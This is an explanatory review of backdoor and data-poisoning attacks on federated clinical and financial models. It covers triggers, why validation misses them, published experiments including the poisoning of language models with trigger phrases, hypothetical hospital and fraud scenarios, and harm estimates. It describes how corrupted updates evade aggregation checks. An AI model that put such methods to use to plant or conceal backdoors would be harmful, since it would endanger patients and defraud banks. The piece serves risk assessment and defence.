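# Backdoored clinical and financial models after federated training: misdiagnosis, fraud and detection in use

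## How federated training works and how a hidden fault reaches a decision

Federated learning lets several organisations train one shared machine-learning model while each keeps its records on its own computers. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records, sends the resulting changes in the model to a central server, and gets back a version that combines the changes from all the hospitals. Banks can do the same with payment records. This is useful because confidentiality duties and data protection law often rule out a pooled database, and one hospital or bank may have too few cases of a rare disease or an unusual fraud to train a good model alone.

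The arrangement also means that nobody sees all the training data. An organisation that joins (a *participant*) can send a corrupted contribution, because someone inside it is dishonest or an intruder controls its systems, and the server that combines the contributions (the *coordinator*) has no records to check it against. The hardest corruption to notice is a *backdoor*, a planted fault that gives a chosen wrong output when the input contains a certain feature and leaves other outputs normal. A backdoored model might clear a scan that shows a tumour, or pass a fraudulent payment, and handle everything else as well as a sound model would. Concern about backdoors in federated training goes back to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which showed that a single participant could plant one.

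### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term "federated learning" at Google for training on phones, where photographs and typed messages stay on the device. Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template with five steps:

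1. The coordinator selects the participants for the round.
2. It sends them a training program and the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
3. Each participant trains the model on its own records, which shifts the parameters.
4. The participants send their updates to the coordinator, which combines them by a fixed rule. This step is *aggregation*.
5. The coordinator applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

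The usual rule is a weighted average called federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most widely employed:

w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

Here w_k is the set of parameters after participant k has trained, n_k is the number of records that participant holds, n is the total number of records across all participants, and w is the new shared model. If one participant holds twice as many records as another, its parameters get twice the weight in w.

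Suppose five hospitals hold 20,000 records each. Then n is 100,000 and every hospital has a weight of 20,000/100,000, or one fifth. For a single parameter, four hospitals return the value 0.40 and the fifth returns 0.90. The new value is 0.2 × (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.90) = 0.50. It would have been 0.40 if the fifth hospital had agreed with the rest, so that hospital has moved the shared value one fifth of the way towards its own. No one can tell from these numbers why the fifth hospital's value was different. The hospital may treat older patients, use another make of scanner, or have an intruder on its network. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list such differences between participants' data among the factors that raise the risk of poisoning, since an attacker can exploit them.

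McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two neural networks produces a usable one. They trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own sample of 600 images. When the two networks had started from different random parameters, their average performed poorly. When they had started from the same parameters, the average fitted the full training set better than either network did. This is why every round of federated training begins by sending participants a common model. The side effect for security is that each participant, honest or not, holds a current copy of the whole model.

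### A few institutions, or millions of phones

Avent and colleagues distinguish federations of organisations, which typically have 2 to 100 members, from federations of devices, which can have up to ten billion. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also put the usual maximum for organisations at about a hundred. In a phone federation, the coordinator selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, and any one phone will probably take part only once during training. In a federation of hospitals or banks, the coordinator can identify each member, and most members take part in every round.

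An attacker who controls one phone among 1,000 in a training round has about a thousandth of the weight, and only once. An attacker who controls one of the five hospitals has a fifth of the weight in every round, and can watch how the shared model responds and adjust. Avent and colleagues conclude that control of a single participant may be insignificant among phones but could have enormous impact among institutions. However, a consortium of five can vet its members and bind them by contract, which no one can do with a million phones. Vetting helps less against an attacker who compromises an honest member's server than against a dishonest member.

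The hospitals in the example hold the same kinds of facts about different patients, which is the ordinary (or horizontal) form of federated learning. In *vertical federated learning*, the organisations hold different facts about the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city with many customers in common; Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, pair a bank's financial data with an insurer's medical histories. The organisations exchange intermediate results instead of complete sets of parameters, sometimes without a central server, so the averaging formula above does not apply. A corrupted participant controls some of the facts about every customer, rather than all the facts about a separate group of people, as a corrupted hospital does.

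### What a backdoor is, and what resembles one

A *trigger* is the feature that activates a backdoor. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define it as "a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample" that sets off behaviour the adversary chose. They add that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, because a common one would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

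That definition assumes that somebody tampers with the input, and the same authors write that backdoor attacks require control of data both in training and in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a wider class. Their "semantic" backdoors respond to something already in the scene, such as the colour of a car, so nobody has to alter the image. In a hospital, a trigger that must be inserted endangers only the cases the attacker can reach, but patients with no connection to the attacker can set off one that occurs naturally.

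Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. *Clean accuracy* is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. If 1,000 scans of ill patients carry the trigger and the model returns "healthy" for 950 of them, the attack success rate is 95%. Careful measurements exclude inputs for which the chosen output is correct, because a model without a backdoor would also give that output. The two numbers mean little separately, since a model that calls every patient healthy would have an attack success rate of 100% even without a backdoor.

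*Poisoning* is any deliberate corruption of training data or model updates. Its possible results include a backdoor and a *degraded model*, which performs worse in general. Vassilev and colleagues write that such degradation usually shows up in the standard performance measures, and that causing it in a federation usually takes a large percentage of corrupted participants. The boundary between a backdoor and general degradation is not sharp. Avent and colleagues point out that a fault tied to a feature present in every test case is, in effect, general degradation.

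An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and alter only the input at the time of use, creating an *adversarial example*. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an adversarial example exploits the existing boundaries a model draws between classes, whereas a backdoor moves those boundaries. Retraining without the malicious participant's contributions should remove a backdoor, but it would leave the model as vulnerable to adversarial examples as before.

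Some faults are honest mistakes. Avent and colleagues mention a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of one participant's images, which the coordinator cannot detect directly because it never sees the images. Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues (2023) write in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* that genetic studies with too few non-European subjects arguably "poison" models against those populations. That harm is real, but the word is better kept for deliberate acts because, according to a July 2026 legal commentary at Mondaq, the investigation, legal analysis and repair all depend on whether anyone intended the harm. Avent and colleagues expect innocent failures to be less damaging than attacks but potentially more common, so an odd update or an unexplained cluster of errors is not in itself evidence of an attack.

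### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

Before release, the developers test a model on cases it has not seen. A test set might contain 10,000 ordinary cases, none with the trigger. A second set of 1,000 cases that all carry the trigger is hypothetical, because only someone who knew the trigger could assemble it.

| | Sound model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 10,000 ordinary cases | 9,400 (94%) | 9,400 (94%) |
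| Wrong on 1,000 triggered cases | 60 (6%) | 950 (95%) |

The developers see only the first row, where the models have identical results. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of clean accuracy, which the fault does not change.

A few triggered cases might get into the test set by chance, but they would barely change the score. If 10 of the 10,000 cases carry the trigger, the backdoored model gets about nine more cases wrong than the sound one, and its score falls from 94% to 93.91%. Chance alone moves a score of 94% on 10,000 cases by about 0.24 percentage points in either direction (one standard error). Lowering the score by twice that amount would take about 53 triggered cases, or one in every 190, and the trigger must be rarer than that.

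Avent and colleagues warn that a backdoor may not show up in accuracy figures, even when the coordinator measures accuracy separately for each participant. Alhawas and Rassam likewise describe a backdoor as leaving validation performance otherwise unchanged. A test set built around suspected triggers can expose the backdoor, but building one requires a good guess about what the trigger is.

### What Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed

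In the experiments, the attacker fully controlled one or a few participants, including their local data, their local training and the updates they sent to the coordinator, but had no control over aggregation or any other participant. The tasks were recognizing objects in small photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10 and predicting the next word in Reddit posts.

A single attacker, selected in one round, brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task, meaning that every test input with the chosen feature received the attacker's output. Accuracy on the main task stayed high. In the word-prediction task, which had 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled 8 of them reached 50% backdoor accuracy. An attacker who could corrupt only the participants' data, and not their updates, needed 400 to reach the same accuracy. This fifty-fold difference was the paper's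 main contribution. Earlier work on poisoning had focused on bad data, but federated training also lets participants change the model directly.

The experiments show that such an attack is possible, but their conditions differ considerably from those in a hospital or a bank. Neither task was clinical or financial, and an attack counted as successful if the backdoor worked well for at least one round, which is a low bar for a model that will be in use for years. Vassilev and colleagues write that models forget most such backdoors unless the compromised participants keep taking part. Forgetting offers less protection in a small consortium, where members ordinarily take part in every round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the attack in which a participant replaces the shared model late in training as highly effective but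 less realistic in practical systems, because it assumes a stronger attacker.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also argued that federated learning is vulnerable in general because nobody can guarantee that all of several million participants are honest. That argument applies to training across phones, whereas the concern for institutions has to rest on how much each member influences the shared model and how little the coordinator can see.

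### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues note that in a model that represents text by the words it contains, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words the user typed. Such a leak would be worse with medical records. *Secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method, prevents this kind of leak by showing the coordinator only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of participants agrees on random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each update then looks like noise to the coordinator, and the random numbers cancel when the coordinator adds the updates together.

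In the five-hospital example, the coordinator would learn that the five values add up to 2.50, an average of 0.50. The total would be the same if every hospital had sent 0.50, so the coordinator could not tell that one hospital sent 0.90, or which one it was.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since the coordinator can neither spot an anomalous update nor trace it to its sender. They also reported that the checks they tried on individual updates failed to stop the attack. Avent and colleagues see a general tension between privacy and robustness, because many aggregation rules that limit the influence of outliers need operations other than addition, while secure aggregation was designed to compute sums. Cryptographic proofs that an update stays within a permitted size could partly reconcile the two, but efficient versions were still a research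 problem when they wrote. Updates also remain untraceable after training, so if a hospital discovers a backdoor a year after release, the coordinator may have no record of which participant sent what.

### From an update to a harmful decision

A backdoor does no damage until a person or program acts on a wrong output. Suppose the five hospitals train a model that sorts chest scans into urgent and routine, and one hospital's update carries a fault. Even this step is difficult in the real world, according to Vassilev and colleagues, because poisoning requires control over part of the training. The coordinator then averages the update with four honest ones, which dilutes the fault, and later honest rounds may dilute it further. If the fault survives, the model still passes validation.

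According to Avent and colleagues, a federated model then usually goes through the same launch process as any other model, with manual checks, a comparison against the old model and a staged introduction. This process catches a model that performs badly on cases from the first few weeks, but it has no particular means of catching one that performs badly only on later cases. The released model runs at all five hospitals, so the fault also reaches patients whose own hospital did nothing wrong.

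Eventually a scan with the trigger arrives, and the model marks it as routine. The effect depends on how the hospital uses the output. If a radiologist reads every scan promptly, they may catch the error, unless they defer to the machine (*automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better). If the output decides the order of the queue, the patient waits. A bank's fraud model may approve a payment with no person involved, so nobody checks the wrong output before the bank acts on it. Even a wrong action does not always end in harm, because the patient may come back with symptoms in time and the bank may recover the money.

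The steps after release multiply:

expected harmful cases = N × p × s × a × h

N is the number of cases the model handles, p the share that carry the trigger, s the attack success rate, a the share of wrong outputs that lead to a wrong action, and h the share of those actions that do harm. The attacker's purpose affects p most. A fraudster who knows the trigger can use it as often as he dares, while the frequency of a trigger that occurs naturally in patients depends on how many of the model's cases involve such patients.

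Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a model processes 200,000 scans a year, one in every 20,000 carries a trigger, and the attack succeeds 95% of the time. Ten scans carry the trigger, and the model gets nine or ten of them wrong. If staff act on four in five of those wrong outputs, and half of the resulting actions do harm, about four patients a year are worse off. A model with 94% accuracy also makes about 12,000 ordinary errors a year, so whoever monitors it must distinguish these from the nine or ten errors caused by the backdoor. For many of these cases, the true diagnosis becomes known only weeks or months after the prediction, a gap called *label delay*.

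## Scenarios of harm and the record of incidents

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) use the results of 41 studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attacks on clinical AI and show how poisoning could affect patients. They did not attack any real system or produce new data. The table summarizes each scenario and gives their estimate of how long the attack would go unnoticed, along with their confidence in that estimate.

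| Target | Attacker | Harm | Time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Insider with access to the image archive | Missed pneumonia in chosen groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises on treatment | Insider who can submit feedback | Biased choice of medication | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider with system access | Schedules that favour some providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
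| Federated pathology model | Compromised institution | Misclassified rare cancers | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Software that writes up consultations | Organized group of fake patients | Corrupted records for every model trained on them | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | Bias towards some centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Insider with access to past crisis records | Lower priority for chosen groups | Over 1 year | Low |
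| General medical model bought from a vendor | State, competitor or vendor insider | The same fault at 50–200 institutions | Over 1 year | Medium |

"High" confidence means direct support from experiments relevant to health care, "medium" means support from similar work in other fields, and "low" means extrapolation with significant uncertainty. None of the eight scenarios is rated "high".

Abtahi and colleagues gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks with measured results, so their analysis can show that poisoning works in a laboratory but not how often it fails. Its summary figure, a success rate of typically 60% or more, is therefore a poor forecast of what an attacker would achieve in a hospital.

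### The federated scenario

In the federated scenario, 20 to 50 institutions jointly train a model that classifies tissue samples. An attacker compromises one institution and sends corrupted updates during training. The coordinator uses an aggregation rule designed to resist outlying updates, but the corrupted updates get through, and every institution receives a model that systematically misclassifies rare cancers. Privacy protections restrict the inspection of records and individual updates, so the source of the fault is hard to trace. Abtahi and colleagues think detection would require a forensic analysis of the model's parameters, which they say current health care federations do not carry out, though they name no federation as an example.

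Part of the experimental basis for these scenarios comes from Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained a model on 60,000 small pictures of clothing and shoes, divided among ten participants. An attacker controlled one participant and the updates it sent. After three rounds, the shared model confidently classified a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker while still performing well on ordinary test pictures. A coordinator who examined each update could have caught this attack, but a modified version escaped the same checks in almost all rounds.

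This experiment supports one step of the scenario, in which a single corrupted participant causes a wrong output everywhere, but the rest of the scenario goes well beyond what the experiment tested. The attacker had a tenth of the weight, whereas one of 20 to 50 equally sized institutions would have between a twentieth and a fiftieth. The attack also targeted a single picture, or ten in some tests, rather than a type of disease.

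A model that misclassifies a whole type of cancer is easier to catch than one with a rare trigger. Suppose a test set of 10,000 tissue samples includes ten of a rare cancer. If the model gets all ten wrong instead of one, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.09 percentage points, but results broken down by cancer type would show ten errors in ten. The fault could stay hidden only if the test set contained hardly any such samples, nobody checked the results by type, or the fault affected only some samples of that cancer.

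### The estimated delays

Abtahi and colleagues say in a note on method that their detection times are expert judgement and "carry inherent uncertainty". They describe no survey or calculation behind the figures, which vary within the paper: delays commonly last 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in the results, and often 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusions. One summary passage presents the 6 to 12 month range as part of the empirical findings, which contradicts the note on method.

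The reasons given for expecting long delays in detection are more convincing than the figures given for their length. Errors concentrated in one group of patients can look like a familiar health disparity, so staff may not suspect an attack. The United States has only about 40,000 organ transplants a year, and the outcomes take years to appear, so a biased allocation is hard to establish statistically. But these reasons are not enough to estimate whether detection would take six months or two years, which depends on how many patients carry the trigger, how soon doctors learn the true diagnosis, and whether anyone compares outcomes between groups.

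Abtahi and colleagues also mention a real systematic error that lasted for decades. A formula for kidney function included an adjustment for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until it was removed in 2022. The case shows how long a biased calculation can remain in clinical use, but it is weak evidence about backdoors because the adjustment was published and doctors applied it knowingly.

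### Does the number of poisoned samples matter, or their share?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, usually 100 to 500, and not on their share of the training data. If this is right, joining a larger federation does not protect a hospital, because additional clean records would not weaken the backdoor. The researchers attribute the effect to repetition. Over three to five passes through the training data, 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, however many clean samples there are.

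The best support comes from research on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

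When Souly and colleagues gave existing models a further round of training on a smaller dataset, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The team tested only a few simple kinds of backdoor, and did not examine whether backdoors planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable assistant.

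Other studies that Abtahi and colleagues cite fit the claim less well. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) held the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many tasks (types of exercise, such as answering questions or writing titles) they were spread across. When the examples came from two tasks, the trigger lowered the model's score on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model. When they came from 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. The distribution of the poisoned examples therefore also matters.

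Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested on images whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the dataset. They kept the share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, which changed the number of poisoned images. Every attack should have worked better on larger datasets if only the number mattered, and success rates should have stayed level if only the share mattered. They found no consistent trend across the attacks and concluded that the share alone is a poor measure of an attacker's strength, a weaker claim than the one Abtahi and colleagues make.

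Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that 500 poisoned samples do not guarantee success. Under conditions close to those of the original papers, two backdoor attacks succeeded 86% and 69% of the time. The researchers then ran a standardized test on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used. They allowed 500 poisoned images, each only slightly changed, and trained the model from scratch. The same two attacks succeeded 1.00% and 2.67% of the time.

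Abtahi and colleagues write that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned samples to backdoor a medical imaging model, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. They cite the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The case studies in the 2017 version use handwritten digits and traffic signs, and the attacker runs the training process. A radiology technician who can only add images to an archive has far less control, so *BadNets* is weak evidence of what such an insider could do.

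### What changes when a coordinator averages updates

Only one row in Abtahi and colleagues' evidence table concerns federated training. It lists a success rate of at least 60% for 250 poisoned samples and one malicious participant in a simulated federation. The row cites a study by Wan and colleagues, whose main experiments involve no federation. The table also refers to a list of supplementary references, which may include a better source, but the row does not identify one.

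The claim may not carry over to federated training. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 institutions with 20,000 samples each, one of which adds 250 poisoned samples, or 0.025% of the combined million. If the institutions pooled their data, the shared model would train on the poisoned samples directly. In a federation, only one institution's copy of the model trains on them, and that copy has a weight of one fiftieth in the average.

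In the earlier example of five hospitals, one hospital's difference of 0.50 moved the shared value by 0.10. Among 50 institutions of equal size, the same difference would move it by only 0.50/50 = 0.01. If 250 poisoned samples cause that difference, their effect is ten times as large in the smaller federation.

This arithmetic covers a single round. The corrupted institution can push the model in the same direction in every round, while training by the honest institutions undoes part of the change, much as further clean training weakened the backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. A neural network's outputs also do not change in proportion to its parameters. Only experiments can establish how many samples an attacker would need over many rounds.

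Bhagoji and colleagues report that ordinary mislabelled data did not work as an attack in their federation, even when the number of wrong labels was about as large as a participant's whole dataset. With 60,000 pictures divided equally, that would be 6,000 pictures in a federation of ten and 600 in a federation of a hundred, both more than the 100 to 500 samples that are supposed to suffice. This is some evidence against applying that claim to averaged updates, though the comparison is imperfect because the attack was aimed at particular pictures and used no trigger.

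An attacker who controls the model updates can do more than poison training data. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, corrupting only data required far more participants than corrupting updates. The pathology scenario assumes corrupted updates, so its feasibility depends less on the number of poisoned samples than on the institution's weight, the number of rounds it joins and the checks the coordinator can make. The claim about sample numbers is well supported for simple backdoors in centrally trained language models, but unproven for federated models of any kind.

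### Fraud, money laundering and credit

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, links backdoors from federated training to fraud screening and credit approval. It also describes corrupted updates that gradually degrade models used to detect fraud and money laundering and to assess credit risk. According to the survey, a model's output often triggers the next automated step, such as blocking a transaction or approving a loan, with little opportunity for a person to intervene.

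In the simplest case, a backdoored fraud model approves a payment that a sound model would have stopped. The victim usually notices the missing money and complains, so the bank learns of the error. But the complaint does not reveal the backdoor, and the bank may record the case as one of the many frauds that any model misses.

No customer reports a loss from money laundering, the movement of criminal proceeds through accounts to disguise their origin, so if the backdoor gives a suspicious transfer a low score, an investigator may never open the case. The bank could then treat the transfer as legitimate when it next trains the model, which would reinforce the fault. Zeng and colleagues warn more generally that financial systems reuse their own outputs as later inputs, so a small error can persist.

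A backdoored credit model might approve a loan for an applicant whose application contains the trigger and who never intends to repay. The bank finds out when he defaults. The model could also refuse applicants with a certain feature, which is harder to discover because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The bank can compare refusal rates between groups, but a difference may have innocent causes.

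### Motives and access

Fraudsters have an obvious reason to plant a backdoor, since they make money from each fraudulent payment the model approves. The motives for attacking a hospital's model are less direct. Abtahi and colleagues list harm to a particular group of patients, sabotage of an institution, damage to a competitor, ideology, and the manipulation of clinical or financial outcomes for personal gain. They also suggest that an insurer might want fewer claims, or a drug company more prescriptions. The paper describes no case in which someone acted on any of these possible motives.

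The two settings also differ in who controls the input. A fraudster submits the transaction himself and chooses many of the details that the model examines, although the bank adds others, such as the account's history. If he knows the trigger, he can also stop using it when he thinks the bank has become suspicious. This fits the general observation by Zeng and colleagues that attackers in finance often act through legitimate channels.

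A patient's scan passes from the hospital's scanner through its image archive to the model. To insert a trigger, an attacker needs access to some part of that path at every hospital where he wants to cause harm. Compromising one participant during training lets him influence the shared model but doesn't give him access to the other participants' scanners.

A backdoor's trigger can also occur naturally, such as a feature common to a certain group of patients. The attacker then needs no access after training, but he cannot choose when the backdoor acts or spare patients he doesn't want to harm. The scenarios largely depend on this type of trigger. Abtahi et al. assume an insider who can corrupt training data but cannot alter how the model operates in use, and in their scenario a pneumonia detector fails for chosen demographic groups. The backdoor experiments on images by Gu et al. and Schwarzschild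 et al. used triggers that somebody adds to the input, so their success rates may not apply to a backdoor that responds to a natural feature of patients.

### How much harm a backdoor could do

A simpler version of the earlier formula for expected harmful cases gives a rough estimate, on the assumption that every uncaught error does harm:

harm = cases × share triggered × success rate × share acted on uncaught

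The calculation for a missed diagnosis must include only patients who have the disease, since a "healthy" result does not harm a healthy patient. The following two examples use invented figures.

In a hypothetical hospital network, a backdoored clinical model processes 100,000 scans a year, and one in 1,000 carries the trigger. Of these 100 scans, 20 show disease. The backdoor causes a false all-clear for 18 of them (90%), and staff fail to catch half of these errors, which leaves 9 missed diagnoses a year.

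Suppose a fraudster submits 2,000 payments of $500 to a bank with a backdoored payment model. Every payment contains the trigger, and together they are worth $1,000,000. The model approves 90% of them, worth $900,000, and 95% of the approved payments go through before anyone reviews them. The loss is $855,000 before the bank recovers any money.

Both results overstate the damage the backdoor causes, because a sound model would also make some of these errors. Subtracting a sound model's error rate on the same cases from the success rate corrects for this. If a sound model would miss 10% of the diseased patients, the backdoor accounts for 20 × (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 8 missed diagnoses instead of 9. If a sound fraud model would approve 30% of the payments, the additional loss is $1,000,000 × (0.90 − 0.30) × 0.95 = $570,000.

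The clinical figure of 9 missed diagnoses is an annual rate, so the total depends on how long the backdoor goes undetected. Estimates of that delay range from 6 to 24 months, which would mean 4 or 5 missed diagnoses at the low end and 18 at the high end, a fourfold difference. For the payment model, the total may depend instead on the fraudster, who could send all 2,000 payments before the first complaints arrive.

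Abtahi and colleagues write that delays of months to years could allow an attack to affect thousands of patients. The attack in the first example would affect far fewer, mainly because its trigger is rare. If one patient in ten had the trigger feature, the same calculation would give 900 missed diagnoses a year. But the model would then produce 1,800 false all-clears in 100,000 scans instead of 18, and would miss 90% of the disease among patients with that feature. Comparing error rates between groups could reveal this quickly if the hospital knew the true diagnoses. An attacker who wants to harm many patients therefore runs a greater risk of discovery.

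The formula also treats its factors as independent, which they may not be. A radiologist is more likely to catch a tumour the model missed if it is large. If the backdoor works best on scans with small or faint tumours, staff will catch fewer of its errors than their average performance suggests.

### Systems in use and reported incidents

Even a large number of federations would pose little danger if they trained models only for research, or ran them beside an existing system that makes the actual decisions, because no one would act on the models' outputs. The number of federated models in routine use therefore matters more than the number of projects.

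There is little evidence on how many federated clinical and financial models are in routine use. Abtahi and colleagues say that hospitals are increasingly using federated learning, but they give no count and name no federated clinical model in routine use. Zeng and colleagues describe financial AI as operating at scale with little human intervention, but that description also covers models a bank trains alone. They note that financial data and deployments are often proprietary, which makes results hard to reproduce. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a federated fraud model is deciding real cases or is still a pilot.

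The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data across the 27 member states, could increase health care's exposure to backdoored models. Abtahi and colleagues describe it as connecting the data of about 450 million patients through federated learning, and warn that three to five compromised states would make up 11% to 19% of the participants. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures that put the scheme into operation, so any use of it to train shared models is still in the future.

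Abtahi and colleagues report no confirmed backdoor in a clinical model, federated or otherwise, and state that their scenarios are not documented incidents. Their nearest precedent is the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders compromised its production process and reached thousands of organizations through its product. The case shows that an attacker can exploit trust in a common supplier, but it involved ordinary software and is not evidence that anyone has planted a fault through federated training.

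A lack of reported cases offers little reassurance, because it is doubtful that victims usually recognize a backdoor or make it public. A hospital may notice the errors but attribute them to drift, an unusual group of patients or an honest fault in the data. Secure aggregation may leave investigators without the individual updates they need to find the source. Abtahi and colleagues add that vendors have reputational and legal reasons to deny or conceal a compromise. A public database of incidents can therefore contain only the cases that were recognized, traced and disclosed.

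Suppose, again with invented figures, that organizations notice the effects of half of all backdoors, trace a fifth of those to poisoning, and disclose half of the cases they trace. Then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5% of backdoors lead to a public report. If ten backdoored models were in use, the probability of seeing no report would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a hundred, it would be 0.6%. On these assumptions, a lack of reports would be good evidence against widespread attacks but very weak evidence against a handful. One should also expect no reports if nobody had attacked a federated model, or if few such models were used for real decisions.

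## Laboratory experiments on clinical models

No one has confirmed a backdoor in a clinical model in use, so the direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted backdoors and counted the wrong outputs. In the experiments on hospital records, researchers trained each model on a single pool of data rather than through federated learning. These experiments show how easily a clinical record can carry a trigger, but not whether a backdoor would survive averaging with updates from honest participants.

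### Predicting death in intensive care

In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) attacked models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. They used data from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymous records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The task covered 21,139 patients, with 17 measurements such as temperature and oxygen saturation from the first 48 hours of each stay.

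The attacker could alter part of the training data, including the recorded outcomes, and could later alter any patient's record, but did not know which type of model the hospital would train. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average across three types of model, and performance on ordinary records barely changed.

The attack worked in both directions, making the model either underestimate or overestimate a patient's risk of death. An underestimate may delay treatment, while an overestimate sends staff and equipment to someone who needs them less. But a hospital under extreme pressure might give priority to the patients with the best chances of survival. An overestimate would then be the more dangerous error, because it could deny care to a patient who was likely to survive.

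### Missing values as a trigger

The 2021 experiment used a change to the measured values as its trigger. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a pattern of missing values instead. Each patient's record in this task is a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, or 816 cells. About 57% of the cells are normally empty, because staff in an emergency cannot record everything. Software fills each gap with the last known value or a standard one. Many models also receive a second grid that marks which cells hold real measurements, and the backdoor responded to this second grid.

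Poisoning 0.4% of the training data gave a success rate of 98% for the simplest of four types of model. The 2021 method needed 3% for the same result. In a dataset of 21,139 patients, 0.4% is about 85 records.

Joe, Park and colleagues also scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they separated patients who die from patients who survive. Random guessing would score 0.115 on their test set. With 2% of the training data poisoned, scores on records with the trigger fell by as much as 0.45, to below the random level, so the models had learned the attacker's rule and not merely lost accuracy. On ordinary records, scores fell by about 0.01 on average.

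Empty cells make a worrying trigger because every record has hundreds of them. A check for impossible values would not catch them, and a doctor who opens the record would see the usual gaps. Yet hardly any patient will match the trigger's exact pattern by chance, because there are 2⁸¹⁶ ways to leave 816 cells empty or filled. Missing values also change for innocent reasons, such as a busy night or a new bedside monitor, so an alarm for unusual gaps would often go off falsely. Hospitals in a federation would also record data differently, though neither study tested a federation.

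The attack requires someone to edit the patient's record while the model is in use, and a person with that access may have simpler ways to do harm. Joe, Park and colleagues add that the attack is hard to carry out on a model that ignores which cells are missing. But such a model loses useful information, because staff tend to take measurements more often when they are worried about a patient.

How common the outcome is also matters. Only 13.5% of the patients in the training data died, so an attacker who relabels deaths as survivals in 5% of the whole dataset changes 37% of the deaths (5/13.5). At that level the models also became worse on ordinary records, because too few genuine examples of death remained. The attack already worked with 2% of the dataset poisoned, which changes 15% of the deaths. For a disease much rarer than death in intensive care, an attacker would be able to poison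 a smaller share of the dataset before the models became noticeably worse on ordinary records.

The researchers also tried to confine the backdoor to one group, patients heavier than 80 kg. When the attacker had enough control over the training data, the attack affected patients in this group much more than others. This partly supports the scenarios in which a model fails only for chosen groups, although the attacker still had to alter each patient's record.

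### Five simulated hospitals

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, simulated five hospitals that trained a model together for 50 rounds. They started from CLIP, a general OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and trained only its final layer, which assigns each image to a class. The images came from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images for testing models. The sets show organs in CT scans (11 classes), colorectal tissue (nine) and kidney cells (eight).

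Most of the paper concerns adversarial examples. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) likewise altered only the images given to the model after training, in a simulation with three participants. Such experiments test the finished model, so they cannot show what a dishonest participant could plant in it.

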